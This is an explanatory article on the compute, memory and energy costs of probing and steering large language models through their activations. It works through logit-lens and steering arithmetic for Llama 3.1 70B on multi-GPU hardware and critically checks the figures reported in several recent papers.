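# The compute and energy cost of probing and steering large language models without changing their weights

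## What does it mean to probe or steer a model without changing its weights?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training on a large amount of text sets the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into a prediction. When the model runs, each layer also computes a temporary vector, called an activation, for each piece of text. Probing and steering use these activations and leave the weights unchanged. Probing means reading activations to predict something about the text or the model's behaviour, such as whether a reply will be rude. Steering means altering activations during the run to change the output.

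Probing and steering both come from research into the internal workings of neural networks. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weights to Activations* that steering now belongs with prompting and fine-tuning as a way to adapt a model, and that an operator can switch it off to restore the original model. Steering requires access to the model's internals. The blogger Sean Goedecke points out that customers who use a model through a company's API can't access its weights or activations. For those with access, setup uses compute and energy once, to collect data, fit the method, and search for the right layer and strength. Each token or request after that requires additional compute and energy.

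### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts that matter here. Software first splits a request such as "Send me the report" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then looks up each token's row in a large table, the embedding matrix, and uses that row as the token's starting vector. This vector has 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, and 1,024 in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small recent one. Older models add a second vector that encodes the token's position, while most newer ones encode position later, in the attention step.

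The vector then goes through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value for every token, compares each token's query with the keys of the tokens up to and including itself, turns the matches into proportions, and mixes the values in those proportions. The feed-forward block works on each token separately: it expands the vector to a longer one, applies a non-linear function and shrinks it back. Each block adds its result to what was already there. Leaving out some normalisation steps, as Zhang and colleagues do:

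x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The vector after layer 20 is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the blocks up to that point. It has the same number of entries at every layer, so a vector added at layer 6 carries through to later layers with the rest of the sum, and a tool built for the final layer can at least take a middle layer's vector as input.

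The output layer multiplies the last vector by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, which gives a score for each possible next token. The software then picks a token according to the scores. One run through the layers is called a forward pass.

### Prompts, answers and the KV cache

The whole prompt is available from the start, so a GPU (the processor that runs most of these models) can process all its tokens together at each layer, in one forward pass. The model has to generate the answer one token at a time, because each new token is part of the input for the next. A 200-token answer therefore takes 200 forward passes, the first of which processes the prompt.

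A token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so its keys and values stay the same as the text grows. Software therefore stores them in memory, in the KV cache, and each pass after the first runs only the newest token through the layers instead of reprocessing the entire text. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 200, the model would process 1,199 token positions with the cache and 219,900 without it. The cache takes up more memory as the text grows.

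When an operator steers a model by changing a token's activation at one layer, the layers above compute different keys and values from it, and these stay in the cache for the rest of the answer. Steering only the prompt can therefore still affect text hundreds of tokens later, and a cache filled without steering doesn't match a steered run. A probe only reads activations, so it leaves the cache unchanged, and a probe on the prompt needs no generated text.

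### Reading and altering an activation

Suppose an operator wants to know whether the model is about to give a polite or a rude reply to "Send me the report", and prefers a polite one. Let h be the activation at the last token of the request, at some middle layer. The numbers below are invented, and h has two entries instead of a thousand or more to keep the arithmetic short. The average activation is (3, 1) over a set of polite examples and (1, 2) over a set of rude ones. For this request, h = (1.5, 1.5).

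A linear probe turns h into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of numbers as long as h. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), maps any number x to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting w and b requires labelled examples. Suppose the fit gives w = (2, −1) and b = −2.5, which puts the dividing line halfway between the two averages. Then w·h + b = −1 and p = 0.27, so a rude reply is more likely.

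The logit lens needs no fitting. It treats the middle layer's activation as if it had come out of the last layer:

z = W_out LN(h)

LN is the normalisation that the model applies just before its output layer, W_out is the output layer's matrix, and z holds one score per token in the vocabulary. A normalisation that divides a vector by its root-mean-square size turns (1.5, 1.5) into (1, 1). If the rows of W_out are (1, −1) for "Gladly" and (0, 1) for "No", then "Gladly" scores 0 and "No" scores 1. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist for the technique and connect it to the additive residual stream. The technique works less well in early layers, where activations may still be very different from those the output layer was trained on.

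Steering adds a vector:

h' = h + αv

The steering vector v is the difference between the two averages, (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1), and α sets the steering strength. With α = 0.5, the activation becomes (2.5, 1). The probe's output rises to 0.82, and the logit lens now gives 0.79 for "Gladly" and 0.53 for "No".

The rise in the probe's score is little evidence that the reply became more polite, because v equals w in this example and adding it was bound to raise the score. Tests of steering need generated text, whereas a probe can be tested on saved activations. Using one direction for both probing and steering can still be useful. ScaleDown's *Steering Activations, Not Pipelines* describes software that projects the activation onto a "hallucination vector" to get a risk score, and steers away from that direction only when the score passes a threshold.

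These methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Ostermann and colleagues concede that the hypothesis may not hold for every concept, layer or model, and that some versions of it become trivial when "linear" is defined loosely. They make the weaker claim that approximate linear structure is common enough for interventions to work in practice. An operator would need to check this for each behaviour, which requires running the model.

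Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced the method of taking v from contrasting prompts in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* and named it activation addition. It needs a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They pad the prompts to the same number of tokens, run the model once on each, record the activations entering a chosen layer, and subtract one set from the other. They multiply the difference by a number that sets the steering strength, add the result to the activations of the user's prompt at the same layer, and let the forward pass continue. The procedure uses no gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which neural networks normally learn.

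With a steering vector for weddings applied at the best layer, GPT-2-XL wrote about weddings in over 90% of completions, compared with about 2% without steering. Steering had a smaller effect on toxicity. In the 6.7-billion-weight OPT model, the average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, while disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8. In Llama-3-8B, toxicity fell from 0.114 to 0.108 with hardly any loss of fluency.

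Computing a steering vector takes only two short forward passes. Turner and colleagues also had to tune the layer and the strength, which can take far more compute. They write that the middle layers work best, as earlier research had led them to expect, but their own sweep for the wedding vector peaked at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL's 48, so an operator can't assume which layer will work best. Trying all 48 layers at a single strength, with 100 completions each, would mean generating 4,800 texts.

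Steering methods also differ in where in the text they add the vector. Activation addition adds it at only some token positions. Inference-time intervention, a related method by Li and colleagues from the same year, adds its vector at every position and uses trained probes to choose which attention heads to change. Inference-time intervention needs dozens of examples, while activation addition needs two.

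### What prompting, fine-tuning and LoRA change

An operator could also steer the model by prompting, which changes the input. For example, the operator can put "Answer politely" in front of each request, and the model processes those extra tokens like any others. Ostermann and colleagues judge that prompting needs very little data and compute but is sensitive to phrasing and to the order of examples.

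Full fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples and may change every weight. The result is a second model as large as the first, which may have lost some abilities. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, achieves much of the same effect while training far fewer values. For each weight matrix W that it adapts, it trains two thin matrices, B and A. If W is square with 4,096 rows, it has 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 8 (eight columns in B, eight rows in A) have 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. W stays frozen during training, but the model then runs with W + BA in its place, so LoRA counts as a small, removable change of weights.

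| Method | What it changes | Training before first use |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Input text | None |
| Full fine-tuning | Potentially every weight | Gradient descent on the whole model |
| LoRA | Chosen weight matrices, through a small added product | Gradient descent on the added matrices |
| Linear probe | Nothing | Fitting w and b on saved activations |
| Logit lens | Nothing | None |
| Steering by difference | Activations | None, only forward passes on contrasting prompts |
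| Steering with a learned vector | Activations | Gradient descent through the frozen model |

Methods that leave a model's weights unchanged can still involve training. Fitting a linear probe takes the least computation, because the large model doesn't need to run once its activations are saved. Learning a steering vector takes more, because each update requires running the model forward and passing gradients back through its layers, even though their weights don't change. Turner and colleagues cite a 2022 method by Subramani and colleagues that repeats this process for each new vector. SprocketLab's *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* (2025) goes further and trains a small LoRA-like adapter on the activations leaving each layer.

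Ostermann and colleagues' ratings for compute efficiency reflect the difference. They give steering by difference a plus, learned vectors a mixed mark, and dictionary methods, which first need a large catalogue of a model's features, a minus. These ratings are judgements from the literature and are not based on a common measurement.

### A weight edit that works as steering

Editing weights and steering activations can be nearly the same thing, as a dispute in November 2026 showed. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) recounts that on 2 November Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT published a blog post claiming that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can "natively" read and write the weights of other networks. In one of their eight experiments, Astra's task was to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics. Astra changed 0.016% of the model's weights, with no training, and accuracy on the MATH-500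 test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) replies that this particular edit is activation steering in another form.

Their case rests on how the edit works, which *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) explains. Qwen tended to get stuck in loops. On 93% of the MATH-500 problems, it reached its limit of 32,768 tokens without an answer, often repeating the same few lines. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each pair containing one example of productive reasoning and one of reasoning that went in circles. It ran all eight texts through the model, averaged the activations for each kind, and took the difference between the two averages to get a "loop direction", u. So far, this is the same procedure used to make a steering vector.

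Astra then put u into the weights. In two layers it edited the last matrix of the feed-forward block. Call that matrix D, and the vector it multiplies m. The edit replaces D with D + u sᵀ, where s holds one number for each entry of m, and multiplying out gives

(D + u sᵀ) m = D m + (s·m) u

The first term on the right is the block's usual output, and the second is a push along u. Their sum is the steering formula with s·m in place of the constant α, so the push varies from token to token with the activations. Wang and colleagues call this context-dependent steering. The identity is exact algebra, so it needs no experimental confirmation.

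Steering can also act like a weight change, since adding the same vector at every token has the effect of adding a constant term to the layer. Turner and colleagues call these "virtual bias terms". Prompts may act like weight changes too. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi and Wunder, 2025) builds on a finding that a prompt's influence corresponds mathematically to an implicit change of weights. However, SprocketLab reports that linear steering at some points in a layer cannot capture everything a weight update does. The contrast method also works on weights. *Steering language models with weight arithmetic* describes fine-tuning one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, then subtracting one set of weight changes from the other. The resulting direction often generalised further than activation steering, but it requires two training runs.

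Barry reports that, of the roughly 10 hours before Astra settled on its edit, finding u took 15 minutes and choosing s, meaning which columns of the matrix to change and by how much, took about 8 hours. On training problems, cancelling the loop direction in every column raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%, and strongly reversing it in just 64 columns per layer raised accuracy to 55%. Accuracy with a random direction was 12.5%. Barry recast the search for s as a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, which his solver finishes in about a minute. His edit changed 16,291 weights, compared with Astra's 130,188, and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's in the same test.

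Wang and colleagues add that a trained s does better still, and that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real output would have. Barry's results support the second claim less strongly. When the direction came from the model's own output, his method scored 47.8% on MATH-500, about four points lower than with synthetic texts, but it scored slightly higher on a test of instruction following.

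These results shouldn't count as evidence that steering adds ability. Astra achieved no meaningful gain in mathematics on Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, so its edit to Qwen seems to have helped by reducing looping. The models were also tiny. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher not involved in the work, says Astra could probably do this only because its training covered similar experiments previously done by humans.

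Editing a model's weights and steering it can produce the same outputs but require different computation. RikiyaT's Hugging Face page *Qwen3.5-0.8B-weight-space-programming* offers the edited Qwen as a separate model, which ordinary software can load and run with no extra step per token. Making the same change by steering requires code that intervenes during each forward pass, but an operator can adjust its strength or turn it off between requests without loading another model.

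### Units

Barry gives Astra's effort in hours and forward passes, neither of which can be converted into electricity use without more information. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. A probe on a 1,024-entry activation takes about 2,000 FLOPs, because each entry needs one multiplication and roughly one addition. A GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour, regardless of its load. A watt measures power, the rate at which a device uses energy, and equals one joule per second. A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules. A GPU that draws an average of 700 watts uses 700 watt-hours in one GPU-hour, but one that spends most of the hour waiting for data and averages 200 watts uses only 200 watt-hours.

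## Why does examining a very large model take so much hardware?

Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, doesn't fit on a single GPU, unlike the models that researchers steered in the examples above. Suppose it writes a text of 1,500 tokens, and a researcher wants to follow its next-token predictions through every layer with the logit lens. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 80 layers, a width of 8,192 (the number of entries in each activation) and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens (128,256 exactly, according to the configuration file of a copy on Hugging Face). mlx-community's *Meta-Llama-3.1-70B-bf16*, a 16-bit copy of the model, has 70.6 billion weights.

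### Holding the weights

In 16-bit precision each weight takes up two bytes, so the weights need about 141 GB. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) rounds the model to 70 billion weights and gets 140 GB. An Nvidia H100 GPU has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs at least two. Storing each weight in 4 bits would reduce the total to 35 GB, which fits on one GPU. However, rounding the weights this way slightly changes the activations, so a finding about the 4-bit copy may not hold exactly for the original. Larger models need several GPUs even in 4 bits. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of what models compute while they process filler tokens, used a 4-bit copy of DeepSeek V3 that took up 110 to 130 GB on each of three H200s, a newer GPU with more memory.

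Tensor parallelism, a common way to divide a model between GPUs, splits each weight matrix into pieces and gives every GPU one piece. Pipeline parallelism instead gives each GPU a set of whole layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, the feed-forward block expands the activation from 8,192 entries to 28,672. With four GPUs under tensor parallelism, each one computes 7,168 of those entries and multiplies them by its share of the next matrix. This produces four partial results with 8,192 entries each, which the GPUs have to add together before the next block can start. The attention block ends with the same kind of addition, so one token requires 160 exchanges between GPUs over the 80 layers. Each partial result is only about 16 kB, but the GPUs have to wait for one another every time. Generation is still faster because they read their shares of the weights simultaneously. However, any one GPU holds only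 part of a vector from inside a block, so a researcher who wants the whole vector has to combine the parts.

The KV cache takes up memory too. Meta kept it small by letting groups of eight query heads share one key and one value, so each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values per token rather than 64 of each. MinIO's *KV Cache Sizing* gives 327,680 bytes per token for this model, or 0.49 GB for 1,500 tokens. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, the cache takes up 43 GB.

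### Why FLOPs are a poor guide to speed

Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass takes about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N weights. For Llama 3.1 70B, that is 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or 2.1 × 10^14 for a 1,500-token text. The formula leaves out the comparison of each token with earlier ones, which adds about 3% by the end of the text. Meta got about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second from each H100 when it trained the 405-billion-weight Llama 3. At that rate, two H100s would finish the arithmetic for the text in about a quarter of a second.

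In practice, two H100 GPUs need at least 31 seconds to generate 1,500 tokens with a model that has 140 GB of weights. They have to read nearly all the weights from memory for each token, and each GPU can read at most about 3.35 TB per second, so the reading takes 21 milliseconds per token. The GPUs' arithmetic units are idle for most of that time.

*Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) sets out the standard test for whether memory or arithmetic limits a computation's speed. A computation's arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOPs it performs per byte loaded from memory. A processor's machine balance is its peak FLOPs per second divided by the bytes per second its memory can deliver. Memory is the limit when the intensity is below the balance, and arithmetic is the limit when it is above. Generating one token takes two FLOPs for each two-byte weight, so its intensity is about 1. Meta's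 training rate was 41% of the H100's peak, which implies a balance of about 290, so memory limits the speed of generating a token on that chip.

Prompt processing differs from generation because the GPU handles all the prompt's tokens together and uses each weight it loads for every one of them. A 1,500-token prompt therefore has an intensity of around 1,500, and arithmetic limits the speed. For the Qwen3 model, *FengHuang* (2025) estimates that generation moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per FLOP as prompt processing. *SPAD* (2025) notes that arithmetic is not always the limit, because very short prompts reuse the weights too little and attention in very long prompts puts more pressure on memory.

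Researchers can use this difference when collecting activations. They can generate the text with ordinary fast software, then run the finished text through the model once and save the activations during that pass. If they steered the first run, they must apply the same steering in the second. The extra pass doubles the FLOPs but adds only about 1% to the time.

The extra pass takes more time on a busy server. Servers usually batch requests, generating many answers at once so that each weight they load is used for several tokens. Large enough batches can make arithmetic speed the limit, but with moderate ones the limit is often still memory bandwidth. In a *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) example with 64 requests at a time, a GPU using 80% of its memory bandwidth uses only 12% of its arithmetic capacity. *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025) reports that, on the hardware it modelled,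 memory limits generation at clock speeds of 600 MHz and above, so raising the clock speed further makes little difference. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), Nvidia's move from the A100 to the H100 increased arithmetic speed more than memory speed, so memory now limits a larger share of generation.

*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) reports speeds for two Llama models on the same four RTX A6000 GPUs, using a system that saves activations during generation. The 70B model needs almost nine times as many FLOPs per token as the 8B model, yet it produced about 20 tokens per second and the 8B model only 20 to 25. Together, four A6000s can read about 3.1 TB per second from memory, which limits the 70B model to 22 tokens per second, so it ran close to its limit. The same calculation gives the 8B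 model a limit of about 190 tokens per second, so something else must have slowed it down, probably fixed delays at each step, such as starting operations and exchanging results between GPUs.

These figures may be unreliable. The caption of the paper's table of average speeds still contains an instruction to replace dummy values with measured results. For 1,500 tokens on the 70B model, the text gives 75 seconds and another table gives 61.3 seconds. The 61.3-second figure looks too low, because the GPUs would need about 68 seconds just to read the weights.

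Long generation times add up when a researcher compares many settings. A search that requires 4,800 texts, like the earlier 48-layer example, would keep two H100s busy for about 42 hours if they generated 1,500-token texts one at a time.

### Saving the activations

For T tokens, d entries per activation, L layers and C kinds of activation per layer, a researcher has to store T·d·L·C numbers. With one kind of activation, the example requires

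1,500 × 8,192 × 80 × 2 bytes = 1.97 GB

Desai and colleagues save three kinds of activations: the output of the attention block, the output of the feed-forward block, and the residual stream after both. These take up 5.9 GB. With the weights and the KV cache, the total is about 148 GB, which fits on two H100s but leaves little room for temporary data.

Saving activations takes more memory as texts get longer and batches get larger. For each token, one kind of activation takes up four times as much memory as the keys and values in the cache. At 131,072 tokens, it would need 172 GB, more than the weights. Generating 64 texts of 1,500 tokens at once would require 126 GB for one kind of activation and another 31 GB for the KV cache. Batching makes better use of the weights but can require more GPUs when the researcher saves all the activations.

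Many methods need much less. Saving one layer's activations for all 1,500 tokens takes 25 MB. Even reading every layer takes little memory if the researcher needs only one token. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, join the activations from all layers into one vector so that they can move a probe between models without matching up the models' layers. In their trivia tests, they read only the last token of the prompt. Their main experiments used models of 3 to 12 billion weights. In Llama 3.1 70B, the joined vector would have 655,360 entries and take up 1.3 MB per token.

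### Turning activations into vocabulary scores

The logit lens turns each activation into 128,256 scores, nearly 16 times as many numbers as the activation contains. Saving these scores for every layer and token would take 31 GB, or 92 GB for three kinds of activation. The model and the scores would then nearly fill three H100s.

A researcher rarely needs every score. Keeping the ten highest at each layer and token position, along with the vocabulary tokens they belong to, takes about 7 MB. But the GPU still has to compute all the scores to find those ten. For one activation, that takes 2 × 8,192 × 128,256 FLOP, or 2.1 × 10^9, which is 1.5% of a forward pass. The model already does this calculation once per token. Repeating it at all 80 layers takes 1.7 × 10^11 FLOP per token, about 20% more than the forward pass. Doing so for three kinds of activation takes 5.0 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or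 3.6 times the forward pass.

Software can postpone this work until the text is finished, which reduces memory traffic but not the number of FLOPs. The output matrix takes up 2.1 GB. If the GPUs multiply each activation by it separately during generation, they read the matrix 80 times per token. That is 168 GB, more than the forward pass reads, so it would more than double the time per token. If they instead save the activations and later process all 1,500 from one layer together, they read the matrix once per layer, or 168 GB for the entire text. Arithmetic then limits the speed, and two H100s would need about a third of a second. Each layer's scores take up 385 MB until the software has picked out the highest ones.

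Postponing the analysis also means that the GPUs holding the model don't have to do it. *Reading Between the Dots* saved activations to disk and converted them to vocabulary scores afterwards. It reports that an ordinary processor can do the conversion in tens of minutes per experimental condition of about 1,000 examples.

The only way to reduce the FLOPs is to compute fewer scores. A researcher who only wants to know whether "Gladly" scores higher than "No" needs just two rows of the output matrix. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to trained lenses, which pass the activation through a learned matrix before the output layer to correct for differences between middle and final layers. During training, every lens normally scores the whole vocabulary at every token, and these scores can take up more memory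 than anything else. When only the 256 tokens that GPT-2 Small rated most likely were scored, peak memory fell from 16.3 to 4.7 GB and training ran 1.59 times as fast, but a measure of the mismatch with the model's final predictions rose from 0.043 to 0.054.

The learned matrices can themselves be very large. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained 482 lenses for Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same width and number of layers as the model in the example. With full matrices, the lenses would have had about 32 billion values, almost half as many as the model has weights. A low-rank version, similar to LoRA, reduced that number by 98.4%. They also ran the training on the 405-billion-weight Llama for eight steps, which was enough to show that it can run on existing hardware but too few to judge how good the lenses would be.

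### Costs that better software avoids

Some logit-lens software runs the model again for every layer it examines. For Llama 3.1 70B, this would take 80 forward passes per token, or 1.1 × 10^13 FLOP. Desai and colleagues rebuilt one such tool, LogitLens4LLMs, and ran it on Llama 3.1 8B as a baseline for their own single-pass system. The baseline took 166 seconds for 100 tokens, and their system took 4. Repeating the pass for each of the model's 32 layers would account for most of this 41-fold difference.

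Running without a KV cache wastes even more arithmetic. The model would process about 1.1 million token positions to write 1,500 tokens, so the FLOPs would rise 750-fold. On two H100s, the time would rise only from 31 seconds to roughly 200, because while the text is short, each pass takes about as long as reading the weights, however many tokens it processes.

Moving activations off the GPU can also slow generation, usually because the copying interrupts the GPU rather than because there is too much data. One token's activations from all 80 layers come to 1.3 MB, which a modern connection to main memory can carry in far less than the 21 milliseconds the token takes to generate. But a simple tool copies each layer's activation separately for every token, which makes 120,000 copies for the whole text. If each copy made the GPU wait a tenth of a millisecond, the text would take 12 seconds longer.

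Fast serving software avoids such waits by recording the sequence of GPU operations once and replaying it without the main processor. In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) write their probing and steering code so that it can be part of this recording. Results that later layers need from earlier ones stay in GPU memory. They report that TransformerLens and NNsight, two popular research tools, slow models down too much for production use.

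Speed optimisations can also discard values that researchers need. Standard serving software uses FlashAttention, which computes attention in small pieces on the chip and never writes the attention proportions to the GPU's main memory. A researcher who needs them has to compute them again or replace that part of the software, as Blum and colleagues did. Saving all the proportions for the example would take 11.5 GB.

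Research projects often write activations to disk, and the files can become very large. *Reading Between the Dots* produced about 50 MB per example and roughly 1 TB in total. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) produced about 3 TB, used three H100s for the larger models, and took several weeks to months. Generating text while saving activations took the most time and was much slower than ordinary generation. By the arithmetic above, saving the activations in a second pass over the finished texts would probably have been faster.

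### How the costs grow

The three sizes of Llama 3.1 share a vocabulary, so comparing them shows how each hardware requirement depends on model size. In the formulas, V is the vocabulary size. The figures are for 16-bit precision, a 1,500-token text, and one kind of activation from every layer.

| Cost | Formula | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2·N bytes | 16 GB | 141 GB | 810 GB |
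| Forward pass, per token | 2·N FLOP | 1.6 × 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^11 | 8.1 × 10^11 |
| Saved activations | 2·T·d·L·C bytes | 0.4 GB | 2.0 GB | 6.2 GB |
| Saved vocabulary scores | 2·T·V·L·C bytes | 12 GB | 31 GB | 48 GB |
| Output projection, per token | 2·d·V·L·C FLOP | 3.4 × 10^10 | 1.7 × 10^11 | 5.3 × 10^11 |

From 70B to 405B, the weights grow almost sixfold and the saved activations about threefold, so the logit lens takes less compute relative to a forward pass. Applying it to every layer takes about twice as many FLOPs as a forward pass in the 8B model, 1.2 times as many in the 70B model, and 0.65 times as many in the 405B model. The number of GPUs depends mostly on the weights. The 405B model needs at least eleven H100s, and since Meta's servers hold eight each, it has to run across two servers.

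The memory for saved activations, vocabulary scores and the KV cache grows linearly with the length of the text. The memory for saved attention proportions grows with the square of the length, because each token has a proportion for every token before it. For a text of 15,000 tokens, these proportions would take up more than 1 TB.

Reading fewer layers proportionally reduces the amount of saved data and the computation for the output projection. When applied to one layer instead of 80, the logit lens adds 1.5% to the FLOPs of a forward pass. The weights still take up 141 GB of memory, and generating the text takes as long as it would without the lens.

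## How can a model spread over several GPUs be read and steered in one pass?

A model computes every layer's activations during ordinary generation, so software can copy or change them as they appear without running the model again. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU holds only its share of a vector inside a block, but after the GPUs add their partial results, each has a full copy of the residual stream.

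The post *vLLM-Lens* introduces a tool from a UK government software repository and explains how to use these copies. Because they are identical, the software can read just one, but it has to add the steering vector on every GPU. If it changed only one copy, the other GPUs would compute their share of the next block from the unsteered activation. To get values from inside a block, a researcher can save each GPU's share and join the shares later. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) did this with the attention queries and keys of a 35-billion-weight model on two H100s.

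### One pass on four GPUs

Desai and colleagues, at the Stevens Institute of Technology, published a system in April 2026 that applies the logit lens and steering vectors to models split across GPUs. It works as follows:

1. The researcher chooses layers, and the software puts a wrapper around each one. A wrapper is code that runs the layer as usual and can also copy or change its values.
2. The model processes the prompt and generates the answer one token at a time, using the KV cache.
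3. At each step, the wrappers save activations for the newest token only. The activations of earlier tokens are already in memory.
4. To steer, the wrapper at the chosen layer adds the vector before the later layers run. The activations saved from those layers then include the effect of steering.
5. After the last token, the software multiplies the saved activations by the output matrix in batches and keeps only the k highest scores for each one.

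In an example from Llama 3.1 70B with k = 3, the logit lens gives scattered predictions at the first few layers and assigns almost full probability to the token "United" at the last three. Some of that agreement is unavoidable, because applying the logit lens to the final layer's output repeats the model's own prediction.

Desai and colleagues timed the system on four RTX A6000 GPUs with 48 GB of memory each. They used two Llama 3.1 models and three Qwen3 models, with 4 to 70 billion weights, and ran each test three times. Llama 3.1 8B generated 500 tokens in 20 seconds with the system and 833 seconds with the baseline. Across texts of 100, 300 and 500 tokens, the system was 33 to 42 times as fast as the baseline. The baseline ran out of memory on the 70B model.

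### What explains the speedup

Most of the speedup comes from running the model once instead of once per layer. The baseline took 1.67 seconds per token, or about 52 milliseconds for each of its 32 passes, and the new system took 40 milliseconds per token. The rest of the design speeds it up by a factor of about 1.3.

Even that factor is uncertain, because the paper is inconsistent about the baseline's hardware. According to the abstract, both systems ran on identical hardware, but the conclusion compares the new system with "prior single-GPU baselines". If the baseline used one GPU, some of the remaining difference may come from the three extra GPUs. Its failure on the 70B model would also mean little, since the weights don't fit on one A6000.

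The original tool may not have the baseline's main fault. In *LogitLens4LLMs*, Wang (2025) describes hooks, functions that run whenever the model reaches a chosen point. They record values after attention, in the residual stream between the two blocks, after the feed-forward block, and at the layer's output. A single pass reaches every hook, and Wang describes no separate pass for each layer. Wang claims a small overhead but gives no running times. The 41-fold figure is therefore evidence only about the version that Desai and colleagues rebuilt.

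Desai and colleagues also conclude that their system works "without extra passes or slowdowns". The design does avoid extra passes, but they haven't shown that it causes no slowdown, because they don't report how fast the same model runs on the same GPUs when nothing is saved.

*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) timed Llama 3.1 8B on a single H100 under light load. Ordinary generation took 7.0 milliseconds per token, and saving activations from every layer raised this to 7.3. One H100 reads memory about as fast as four A6000s combined, so memory speed can't explain the 40 milliseconds that Desai and colleagues needed. Saving activations or slow generation code may be responsible, as well as the fixed delays mentioned earlier.

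Their running times for 500 tokens point to a fixed delay in each layer:

| Model | Layers | Time per token | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 36 ms | 1.0 ms |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 40 ms | 1.3 ms |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 48 ms | 1.2 ms |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 60 ms | 0.9 ms |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 50 ms | 0.6 ms |

In the four smaller models, each layer takes about a millisecond whether the model has 4 billion weights or 32 billion. This suggests that a fixed delay per layer sets the speed, whereas Desai and colleagues take the similar speeds as a sign that their method is largely independent of architecture. At a millisecond per layer, the 70B model would take about 80 milliseconds per token, or 12.5 tokens per second, but it ran faster than Qwen3-32B, which has fewer layers and less than half as many weights. The 70B result could still be right, but the paper doesn't explain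 why the delay wouldn't apply to this model.

The paper's tables don't support some of its other claims either. The abstract gives speeds of 20 to 100 tokens per second, while the tables show 17 to 29. No table has memory measurements to support the abstract's claim that the design reduces activation memory by up to seven times. Given these problems and the leftover note about dummy values in a caption, the exact figures deserve little weight until someone repeats the measurements.

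### The steering results

Desai and colleagues build each steering vector from contrasting pairs of texts, using the activation at the token that carries the label. They add the vector after the normalisation that precedes a layer's feed-forward block, so it changes the block's input and reaches the residual stream only through the block's output. The simpler method described earlier adds the vector directly to the residual stream.

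To measure the effect, they varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5, recorded the model's propensity to produce the label token, and fitted a straight line for each prompt. A steeper slope means the vector has more influence. At layer 35 of Llama 3.1 70B, the average slope was about 0.7, and the line explained 85% of the variation. Steering at earlier layers had much less effect. This is decent evidence that the system can steer a model split over four GPUs, although a change in one token's propensity is a poor guide to the quality of a longer answer.

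The comparison across models is much weaker. The results table lists slopes for layers 35 and 62 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 32 layers, so those rows must have the wrong model or layer number. For Qwen3-14B, layer 35 is near the end of its 40 layers, yet the paper attributes the strong results to middle layers. The abstract reports a mean slope of 0.702 across the datasets tested, but the table's four values for layer 35 average 0.61.

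Desai and colleagues also report that deeper layers need a strength of 4 to 6.5 to raise the propensity by 0.3, compared with about 0.35 at layer 35. They tested strengths only up to 1.5 and report that the effect levels off beyond that. The higher strengths seem to come from extending the fitted line, so steering at those layers might never produce the increase.

### Earlier tools and shared models

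Desai and colleagues argue that existing tools support multi-GPU models less well than single-GPU ones, though some multi-GPU tools were already several years old. *FlexModel* (2023) presented a library for examining models that run on several GPUs or servers. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) described a research library and a service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), that lets researchers experiment on models loaded on shared GPUs.

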